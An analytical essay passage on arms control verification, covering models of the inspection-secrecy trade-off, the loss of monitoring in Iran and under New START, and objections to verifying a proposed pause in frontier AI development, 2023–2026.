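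Demands for strict verification can also be sincere. The Stimson Center points out that judgements of whether a treaty is verifiable depend on assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses. One such assumption, from a conservative contribution to Wellen and Ford's *An Exchange on Arms Control Verification*, is that the United States will keep its promises but a hostile government will not feel bound just because cheating is illegal. Someone who believes this will want more monitoring even without a hidden motive.

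This makes Gallagher's account hard to test. If every strict demand counts as a tactic, no evidence could contradict it. A fair test needs evidence of what people wanted that is independent of their demands, such as private papers or their votes on other treaties. She would be wrong about the practical politics if opponents usually dropped their objections once monitoring met the standard they had set, or if politicians held treaties they liked and disliked to the same standard.

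The record mostly supports her. Her thesis ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Baker Spring likewise still had objections in 2011, after most of the monitoring network had been built. But the Senate unanimously approved the 150-kiloton test limit in 1990 after the two countries agreed on direct measurements, which suggests that some doubters really had wanted better data. The Cold War was also ending, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

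Gallagher had a stake in the question. According to the University of Maryland (2025), she directed the Clinton administration's task force on the test ban and worked to win support for ratification. She did this after the 1999 vote, when she had already published her main argument.

### Why a state that means to comply may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the main obstacle elsewhere. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing to hide. Their model of this problem works as follows:

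1. One state might arm, and a rival watches it. In each round, the rival either offers a settlement of their disputes or starts a conflict, which can be a war or an arms race and costs both sides.
2. The state that might arm decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm. An attempt costs money and may fail.
3. The rival detects an attempt with some probability, which is higher if inspectors are present. The model leaves out false alarms.
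4. Without a deal, the state keeps inspectors out and tries to arm. The rival either puts up with this or starts a conflict. Both outcomes waste resources that a deal would save.
5. A deal deters arming only if the chance of detection is high enough. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
6. Monitoring can also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict. If it reveals too much, the rival does better by attacking than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum.

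A deal is possible only if one side needs no more monitoring than the other will accept. If satellites and spies already provide that much, the two sides can agree without inspectors.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows where the limits come from. Suppose a conflict would destroy 20 units of value, and a state would gain 100 units by arming successfully. Each attempt uses up 2 units and has a 10 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 8 units on average (0.1 × 100 − 2).

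The most the state can lose by cheating is the 20 that the deal saves. It loses this if the attempt succeeds, since the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. With a detection probability of p, cheating does not pay if

(0.1 + 0.9 × p) × 20 ≥ 8,

which requires p to be at least 33 per cent.

The maximum comes from dividing the same 20. The state could always expel the inspectors and try to arm openly, so it will not accept less than 8. That leaves at most 12 for the rival. If inspections give the rival a military advantage worth more than 12, it will attack.

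Suppose that satellites and spies alone have a 10 per cent chance of detecting an attempt, and that inspections can raise this chance but also reveal military secrets.

| Military advantage to the rival from each extra 10 points of detection | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Minimum detection | Maximum detection | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 50% | Yes |
| 6 | 10% | 33% | 30% | No |
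| 3 | 20% | 88% | 17% | No |

Faster arming weakens the deal because it takes more monitoring to deter and leaves less value to offer the rival in return for not attacking.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections gave away no military secrets, even if arming would bring a decisive advantage. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would do no better than if there had been no deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming while the deal held.

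This conclusion depends on their assumption that rounds are short, so that the rival can react before much arming has happened. If each attempt in the example had a 25 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 23, more than the 20 that peace saves. Even perfect monitoring that revealed no secrets could not then support a deal. The model therefore does not resolve the objection that some violations are decisive before anyone can respond.

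### Evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's best case is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at presidential palaces and sites belonging to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes but also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. But Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it may have had more than one reason to obstruct inspectors.

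Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would expose its military weakness, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

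During the Cold War, American officials described the trade-off privately. In a 1951 estimate, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union fewer places to hide weapons but put more American secrets at risk. In 1984 the Defense Department wanted a chemical weapons treaty to give inspectors unimpeded access to all government facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept itself.

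The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending a better solution to the inspection problem would have prevented.

The appendix also argues against explanations that blame domestic politics. On this view, hawks and doves mainly disagree about how likely and how serious cheating would be. If inspections carried no risk, governments could adopt the level of monitoring that the most suspicious group demanded.

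This is a good reply if the suspicious group would accept the treaty once it was satisfied about monitoring. It does not answer the senators in 1999 who wanted to keep testing American warheads, because no inspection of Russia would have met their objection. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise thinks that adversaries' willingness to negotiate at all comes before the problem of verification. The appendix even gives Gallagher some support, since it reports that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

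Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder if sensors improve, if both societies are open, or if a trusted third party carries out inspections and reports only whether the state has complied. But Iraq's experience shows that a rival may infiltrate the third party.

### How the technology affects the trade-off

Some weapons are much easier to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe explain this with two variables in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when distinguishability is low, and they see more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

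| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | High | Low | Treaties monitored by satellite, and later by inspectors as well |
| Nuclear technology | Low | Low | A treaty with international inspections |
| Chemical technology | Low | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological technology since 1953 | Low | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | A treaty without inspectors |

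Nuclear technology shows why both variables matter. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so an outsider has to look inside to tell which. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military and industrial sites, so inspectors there learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk.

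Soviet military missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets during the 1960s. Early in the decade, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear forces. By 1970 it was putting military missiles in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make SALT I possible after an attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman instead credit better satellites. The two explanations are compatible, since analysts can tell two kinds of rocket apart in satellite images only if they look different from above.

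Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by distinguishability and integration. Some technologies changed category over time, so there were 29 episodes in total. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. Five episodes fell into what they call the "dead zone" of low distinguishability and high integration: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and modern biotechnology. Of these, only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

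These results are weaker than they look, because the same two researchers scored the technologies and judged the outcomes, in most cases already knowing the history. Some of their predictions are also loose enough to fit opposite outcomes. The researchers expect "modest" prospects for technologies with low distinguishability and low integration, and they count both the failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear treaty as strong support.

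Chemical and biological weapons are the bigger problem for the theory. The two technologies score the same on both variables, but Vaynman and Volpe place chemical technology among the cases where inspections are feasible and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The variables alone cannot explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. Microbes are harder to monitor than bulk chemicals, but politics probably mattered too, including the American rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

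### Measuring the strength of verification

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify* (2026), scored 31 arms control agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. They did this at Uppsala University during a two-day research event that April, using the university's database of agreements. The score combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
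- how many stages of a weapon's life the monitoring covers
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- what the treaty provides about national technical means

The first four features count for more than the last two. Readers can change the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking changes.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START (1991) | 58.7 |
| New START (2010) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
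| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.8 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored on average about 14 points higher than treaties on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the political conditions of the negotiations explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict terms from the other, whereas treaties with many members tended to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. This fits Gallagher's view that technical need does not determine the standard of verification.

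The scores are only a rough guide. The Antarctic Treaty scores lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the treaty allows on-site inspections and the convention has no inspectors. The scores are also based on what treaties provide for, not on whether anyone broke them.

### Do weakly verified treaties suffer more violations?

Comparing the scores with known violations would not answer this question. The Soviet Union broke the low-scoring Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia broke the high-scoring INF Treaty. The Seabed Treaty has the lowest score in the table, but few governments have ever had much reason to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor.

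States tend to sign treaties that they expect themselves and others to keep, and they demand more monitoring when the temptation to cheat is greater. Inspections can therefore reduce cheating even when inspected treaties are violated more often than uninspected ones. Suppose that ten treaties ban things few governments want and have no inspectors, and one is violated. Ten others ban things governments badly want and have strict inspections, and two are violated. If six of the inspected treaties would have been violated without inspectors, the inspections prevented violations of four.

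Coe and Vaynman's model has an extreme version of this problem. They define a deal as an outcome in which nobody arms, so every deal has perfect compliance, with or without inspectors. Someone who studied only the deals would conclude that inspectors made no difference, even though some of the deals were impossible without them.

Two other biases have opposite effects. Weak monitoring misses violations, so compliance with a poorly verified treaty can look better than it is, as it did with the Biological Weapons Convention until a Soviet scientist defected. Governments that intend to comply have less reason to refuse inspectors, so inspections can look more effective than they are.

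Some sceptics would dispute that states choose their treaties so carefully. The foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, blames a century of disappointing agreements on an idealistic American belief that other parties will keep their word. If that is right, the United States has signed treaties that a more cautious government would have expected others to break, and the poor record of those treaties would be stronger evidence about American judgement than about the value of inspections.

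Comparing the same treaty with and without inspectors would avoid some of these difficulties, provided the inspections stopped for a reason unrelated to compliance. The INF Treaty nearly allows this comparison, because its inspections ended on schedule years before Russia's violation, but Russia had also come to resent the treaty by then.

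## Treaties compared with national intelligence alone: Iran and New START, 2015–2026

Two recent agreements lost their inspectors in stages, so researchers can compare what governments could find out with more and with less access. The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's ability to make material for bombs. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026.

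A government keeps its satellites and spies whether or not it signs a treaty. A treaty adds declarations for analysts to check, access to places that satellites cannot see into, a ban on hiding things from satellites, and agreed grounds for responding to a violation. In return, the government accepts restraints, pays for inspections, exposes some of its secrets and perhaps becomes less vigilant. Asking only whether a rival could cheat undetected leaves out most of this comparison, including what the rival would do without a treaty.

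### A worked example

Suppose that without a treaty, a rival has a 0.9 probability of acquiring a weapon, and that this would cause harm of 50 in arbitrary units. The expected harm is 0.9 × 50 = 45.

With a treaty, the rival cheats with a probability of 0.3, and monitors catch half of any cheating. A violation that they catch does a harm of 40, because the injured side can respond early and with more support from other governments. A violation that they miss does a harm of 100. This is worse than open arming, because the injured side has kept its own promise and has not prepared. The treaty itself costs 10. The expected loss is now

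0.3 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100) + 10 = 31.

The treaty is the better choice even though its verification is far from airtight, with a 15 per cent chance of undetected cheating. But refusing the treaty becomes better once the harm of a missed violation exceeds about 193. At a harm of 300, for example, the expected loss with the treaty rises to 61.

| Harm of a missed violation | Expected loss with the treaty (without it: 45) | Detection needed for the treaty to be better |
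|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | None |
| 300 | 61 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 466 | 97% |

The treaty needs no detection in the top row only because the example fixes the chance of cheating at 0.3. In practice, a rival that expected to escape detection would cheat more often, as deterrence theory predicts. If the chance of cheating is 0.5, having the treaty is as bad as having none, even with the original harms. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore still disagree about the treaty because one of them trusts the rival less.

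The example also leaves out false accusations and the possibility that the treaty will collapse after a few years. Without a treaty, the government could reduce the harm by building up its own forces or bombing the rival's factories, though both have drawbacks. Finally, comparing expected losses equates a small chance of catastrophe with a guaranteed moderate loss, which a cautious government may reasonably refuse to do.

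### What inspectors saw in Iran

Natural uranium must be enriched, meaning its share of the isotope uranium-235 must be raised, before it can fuel most reactors or make a bomb. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs use about 90 per cent. Iran enriches uranium in fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In exchange, the other governments lifted sanctions.

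The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could already visit Iran's declared nuclear plants because Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the deal, its inspectors could also monitor uranium ore concentrate and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. To supply a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium and centrifuges from monitored sites or duplicate the whole supply chain in secret. Iran also began to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the extra work would cost €10.4 million a year at current prices, which is trivial for the governments involved.

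Inspectors still needed national intelligence. Baker notes that they rely on voluntary tips from governments to find undeclared sites. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the following February and found traces of processed uranium, although the warehouse was empty by then. Israeli intelligence had found the site, and the samples gave other governments evidence that did not depend on Israel's word.

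Officials measured Iran's progress by its breakout time, or how long it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. The Obama administration published the estimates for before the deal and under it, and Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, gave the estimate for 2024.

| Period | What inspectors could visit | American estimate of breakout time |
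|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | Declared nuclear plants | 2–3 months |
| January 2016 to May 2019 | Also centrifuge workshops, uranium ore concentrate and, on request, undeclared sites | At least a year |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear plants | 1–2 weeks (July 2024) |
| Since June 2025 | None of the bombed plants | No figure based on verified stocks |

The longer breakout time made monitoring more useful. If inspectors visit a plant once a month, and Iran needs a year to make the material for a bomb, other governments have at least eleven months to respond after a visit reveals the attempt. If Iran needs only two weeks, it could finish between visits.

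### What was lost after 2018

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the deal and the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA could then no longer track Iran's centrifuge production, and says it will never be able to reconstruct the missing record.

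Iran's older obligations still applied, so inspectors kept visiting its enrichment plants until days before Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. They could still measure the most dangerous material very precisely. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By an IAEA rule of thumb quoted in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, this was enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

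The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A year later, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, called this a "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring".

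Commercial satellite pictures showed the IAEA bomb damage and, in early 2026, vehicles regularly passing the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Iran had also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

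American and Israeli intelligence agencies may know more than the inspectors do. Western agencies discovered the underground plant at Fordow before Iran admitted to it in 2009. But in November 2026 the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in pressing Iran to readmit inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The four governments had diplomatic reasons to do so, but the request also suggests that their agencies had not established where the uranium was.

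The deal did provide agreed grounds for a response. Any of the other parties could restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments, and neither Russia nor China could veto this. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. It restored the sanctions the next month but did not bring back the inspectors. That November, on the day the IAEA's governing board demanded more information about the uranium, Iran cancelled an agreement it had signed in Cairo to resume inspections.

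### Objections to using Iran as evidence

Critics of the deal pointed out that it did not limit Iran's ballistic missiles and that its main limits on enrichment would expire, some after about ten years and others after fifteen. They also doubted that inspectors would find hidden work, because Iran could delay a visit to an undeclared site for up to 24 days. The traces at Turquzabad show that uranium is hard to clean away in that time, but computer modelling of a bomb or tests of its non-nuclear parts would leave much less to find.

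Iran also never fully explained the traces that inspectors found at several undeclared sites. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate over these sites since 2019. Even the fullest access had therefore left the IAEA unable to say that Iran had declared everything. The finding does not prove that Iran ran a secret weapons programme during the deal, because much of the suspected work dated from before 2004.

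Iran's breakout time fell from a year to a week or two, but this is weaker evidence for the deal than its supporters often suggest. Iran expanded its programme after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. Saboteurs damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2020 and 2021. Iran's parliament ordered the cuts in inspections within days of the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. These events don't show what Iran would have done without the 2015 deal. International sanctions might have continued and slowed the programme, or war might have come earlier.

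The evidence about information is stronger, because it doesn't depend on Iran's reasons. Inspectors lost count of the centrifuges when they lost access to the centrifuge workshops, and they lost track of the uranium when they lost access to the enrichment plants. Governments' public statements since then have not replaced either count.

### How New START counted warheads

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Each side declared its totals twice a year and, between declarations, notified the other whenever a missile or bomber changed status or location. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or nearly six a day.

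Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases for deployed weapons. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. A false declaration risked exposure even though inspectors saw very few missiles. If one Russian missile in ten had secretly carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile, but the chance would have been about 10 per cent if only one in a hundred had.

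Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told senators in 2026 that the treaty also let the United States demand explanations of suspected violations and required Russia to answer. Without the treaty, American officials can still ask, but Russia is not obliged to reply.

The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. On 28 February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped supplying data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's limits, but the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin would restore the other obligations only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks.

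An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes the duty to report bombers' locations as the "final straw". Ukraine was attacking Russian bomber bases at the time, apparently with help from American intelligence. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that information exchanged to verify a treaty can also help an enemy attack. The military risk was real, though it may not have been Putin's main reason, since he also wanted to pressure Washington over Ukraine.

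### What satellites could still establish

Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. After that, the American government had to judge changes largely without Russian data. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) stated with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The department did not conclude that this threatened American security.

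National intelligence could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one. The department said the treaty had supplied facts about Russian forces that satellites and other remote sensors could not provide on their own. It added that even with inspections and new data, some uncertainty would have remained about the exact number of warheads. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *After New START*, satellites can probably check the limits on missiles, bombers and launchers, but warheads remain harder to count, as they were in the 1970s.

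Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons provide a rough comparison, because New START never covered them. For several years the American government could estimate only that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads for these weapons. These warheads are harder to count even in principle, because Russia stores them away from their launchers and most of the launchers also carry ordinary explosives. The treaty therefore explains only part of why this estimate is less precise than the declared total of 1,549 warheads under New START. Here too, intelligence could still give some indication of large changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* quotes a 2026 State Department finding that there were no signs of a large-scale increase.

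Outside analysts depend even more on treaty data. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) used Russia's declared totals to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried. They expect confidence in such estimates to fall as the last declaration gets older. They estimate that Russian missiles carried about 1,596 warheads in March 2026, 46 more than the expired limit for missiles and bombers together. Yet they think Russia appears to have stayed within the limits. Their estimate is too rough for a difference of 46 warheads to show that Russia exceeded them.

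The small differences matter little while each side has well over a thousand deployed warheads. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent without building new missiles. It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but adding warheads could take months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles. If American intelligence can recognise a large increase while it is happening, as the State Department's confidence suggests, the United States would have time to respond to most of it. The loss of New START's monitoring is therefore less dangerous than the loss of inspections in Iran, where material for ten bombs may be missing.

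### The case for letting New START expire

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently did not reply before the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official who later that month gave details of the alleged Chinese test, then rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal".

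His main complaint was about which weapons New START covered. He divided the long-range and shorter-range nuclear weapons of the United States, Russia and China into six blocks. "Only two blocks out of six were captured by treaty," he said, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Even perfect monitoring of Russian long-range missiles would not have resolved his complaint, because the United States would still have had to limit its own forces while China expanded. In the worked example, his objection corresponds to a treaty cost above 10, with the chance of detection unchanged.

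Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the treaty made only the United States reduce its deployed forces. Schneider is right that Russia was already below the limits when the treaty took effect in 2011, with 1,537 deployed warheads against 1,800 American ones. But Russia's declared total rose to 1,796 in September 2016 and then fell to 1,444 by February 2018, when the limits became binding. Russia was retiring old missiles and may have planned some of this reduction anyway, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that the treaty restrained only the United States.

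Schneider also calls Russian violations of arms control treaties the norm. Someone who agrees will put the chance of cheating well above the 0.3 in the example. But even critics of New START valued some of the information it supplied. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chaired a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) two days before the treaty expired, said it had "for a while" provided some transparency and predictability. That benefit was gone by February 2026. An extension without inspections or data would mainly have preserved Russia's promise to observe the limits and both countries' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* predicts that American and Russian intelligence agencies will feel the treaty's absence more in the coming years.

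### Do treaties make intelligence agencies more alert?

A treaty can oblige officials to keep watching the other side, though Senator Wallop feared that treaties breed complacency. When the Senate approved New START, it required the executive branch to certify every year that American satellites and other sensors could monitor Russian compliance, and to tell the Senate of any sign that Russia was planning a breakout. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* points out that these duties ended with the treaty.

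A duty to report is weak evidence that agencies noticed more. Officials can certify that their satellites are adequate without improving them, and analysts who concentrate on the weapons a treaty limits may pay less attention to others. Intelligence funding also does not automatically rise when a treaty ends. The Federation of American Scientists reports cuts at the State Department, the nuclear agency's non-proliferation office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

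Western intelligence agencies missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme while a treaty banned it, but they found Iran's Fordow enrichment plant while the country was under inspection, and the Russian 9M729 missile after INF inspections had ended. These programmes differed so much in size and secrecy that comparing them can't show whether a treaty helped or hindered the agencies. A better test would compare how soon agencies noticed similar programmes with and without a treaty, but much of the evidence for that is still secret.

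NTI wants Congress to put the New START reporting duties into ordinary defence legislation. If Congress did so, the reports could still help the United States stay vigilant without a treaty, but the declarations and inspections would still need Russia's consent.

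## Objections that an AI pause or treaty cannot be verified, 2023–2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. The signatories, among them Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No leading company announced a pause.

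The letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Developers cannot be sure how powerful a model will be until they have trained it, so inspectors would have needed a limit they could measure beforehand. The usual proposal is to limit compute, the computing power used in training.

Several prominent critics had other objections. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought a six-month pause would benefit China. Bill Gates asked who could stop and whether every country would agree to stop. The AI researcher Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to make every team stop without government intervention, which he opposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an international moratorium, the tracking of all advanced AI chips, and a willingness to destroy a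 rogue data centre by air strike.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objected to the proposal for a different reason, which perfect verification would not have addressed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls thinking that the proposal made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones.

### Four different objections

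People who say an AI pause cannot be verified may mean that China would not join, that monitors would miss cheating or detect it too late, or that nobody would punish it.

Schmidt worried that China would carry on. Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security, repeated this worry in a June 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He calls China the greatest barrier to controlling AI and doubts it would take part. This objection is about participation, since a country that never signs has made no promise to verify. It is a good argument against a pause by the United States alone, but most advocates want a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs.

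*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

Anthropic, which builds AI models, has said that cheating would be hard to detect. *When AI builds itself*, which its research institute published on 4 June 2026, describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Training also relies on general-purpose equipment, so possessing it proves little.

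Anthropic's paper also gives a reason to fear late detection, because whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Daley shares this worry. Goldstein expects self-improving AI to shorten the time between advances from months to seconds. If he is right, inspectors could not keep up, but he gives no evidence for such an extreme figure.

Yudkowsky took punishment the most seriously. He proposed air strikes against countries outside the agreement as well as those that broke it, and he wanted governments to fear a violation more than a war. Few governments would promise that in advance, and Fred Iklé raised the same difficulty about nuclear treaties in 1961. Salib's threat against trade is milder and easier to believe. He proposes it as a way to get a deal, but a government that had prepared such measures could also use them against a party that broke the deal.

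Separating these objections shows where better monitoring would help. Suppose monitors have a 70 per cent chance of detecting a covert training run, 60 per cent of detections come early enough for a response to work, and governments act on half of those. A country that cheats then has a 21 per cent chance of facing an effective response (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). If sensors detected every run, but no earlier, that chance would rise to 30 per cent. If governments instead acted on every timely detection, it would rise to 42 per cent without new sensors. These figures apply only to countries that have signed.

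### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic reported in the June paper that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its products and systems. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the paper, warned that AI might become able to design and build its own successors without human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development of the most advanced AI.

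They expected Anthropic to "slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed that let developers verify one another's restraint, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

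An obvious criticism is that Anthropic's statement did not commit it to anything. The statement was worded as a prediction, and the company could carry on as before while it waited for verification systems that did not exist. It also had a commercial interest in sounding responsible. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

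Anthropic also had a respectable defence of the condition, arguing that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. One laboratory could pause alone immediately, but this would mainly change which company was in front. The institute also promised to research verification and to bring governments, researchers and other companies together to discuss it, which a company would have little reason to do if it only wanted an excuse not to slow down.

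The paper does not specify what chance of detecting a secret training run Anthropic would accept, or how large a run monitors would have to catch. The offer can never take effect if "verifiable" means airtight, but it might one day bind the company if "verifiable" means that monitors would probably notice, in time, a run large enough to change who leads.

Favaro and Clark were also only partly right about the history. They cite the INF Treaty as proof that verification is possible, but add that such systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". Most of those decades were spent waiting for the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, and once it was willing, the two sides settled the details within months. The technical work might take longer for AI, because inspectors would need some tools that nobody has finished developing.

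### Goldstein's reply

Goldstein thought Anthropic was right to issue the warning but had understated the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. He listed five obstacles, four of them from Anthropic's paper: the shortage of time, the ease of concealment, the need to cover everyone in the race, and the importance of chips. The fifth was China, a word that does not appear in the paper.

The omission is odd, because Anthropic had written at length about China three weeks earlier. Its paper *2028* (2026) called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. A Chinese official who read both papers could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic wanted a mutual slowdown or a way to preserve the American lead.

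Goldstein says verification would have to account for every competitor, while Anthropic asked for restraint only from laboratories at or near the frontier. Anthropic's narrower demand is more realistic, because a small company with few chips could break a pause without taking the lead, much as a small nuclear test could break a test ban without changing the military balance. Monitors would still have to watch for small companies that were catching up.

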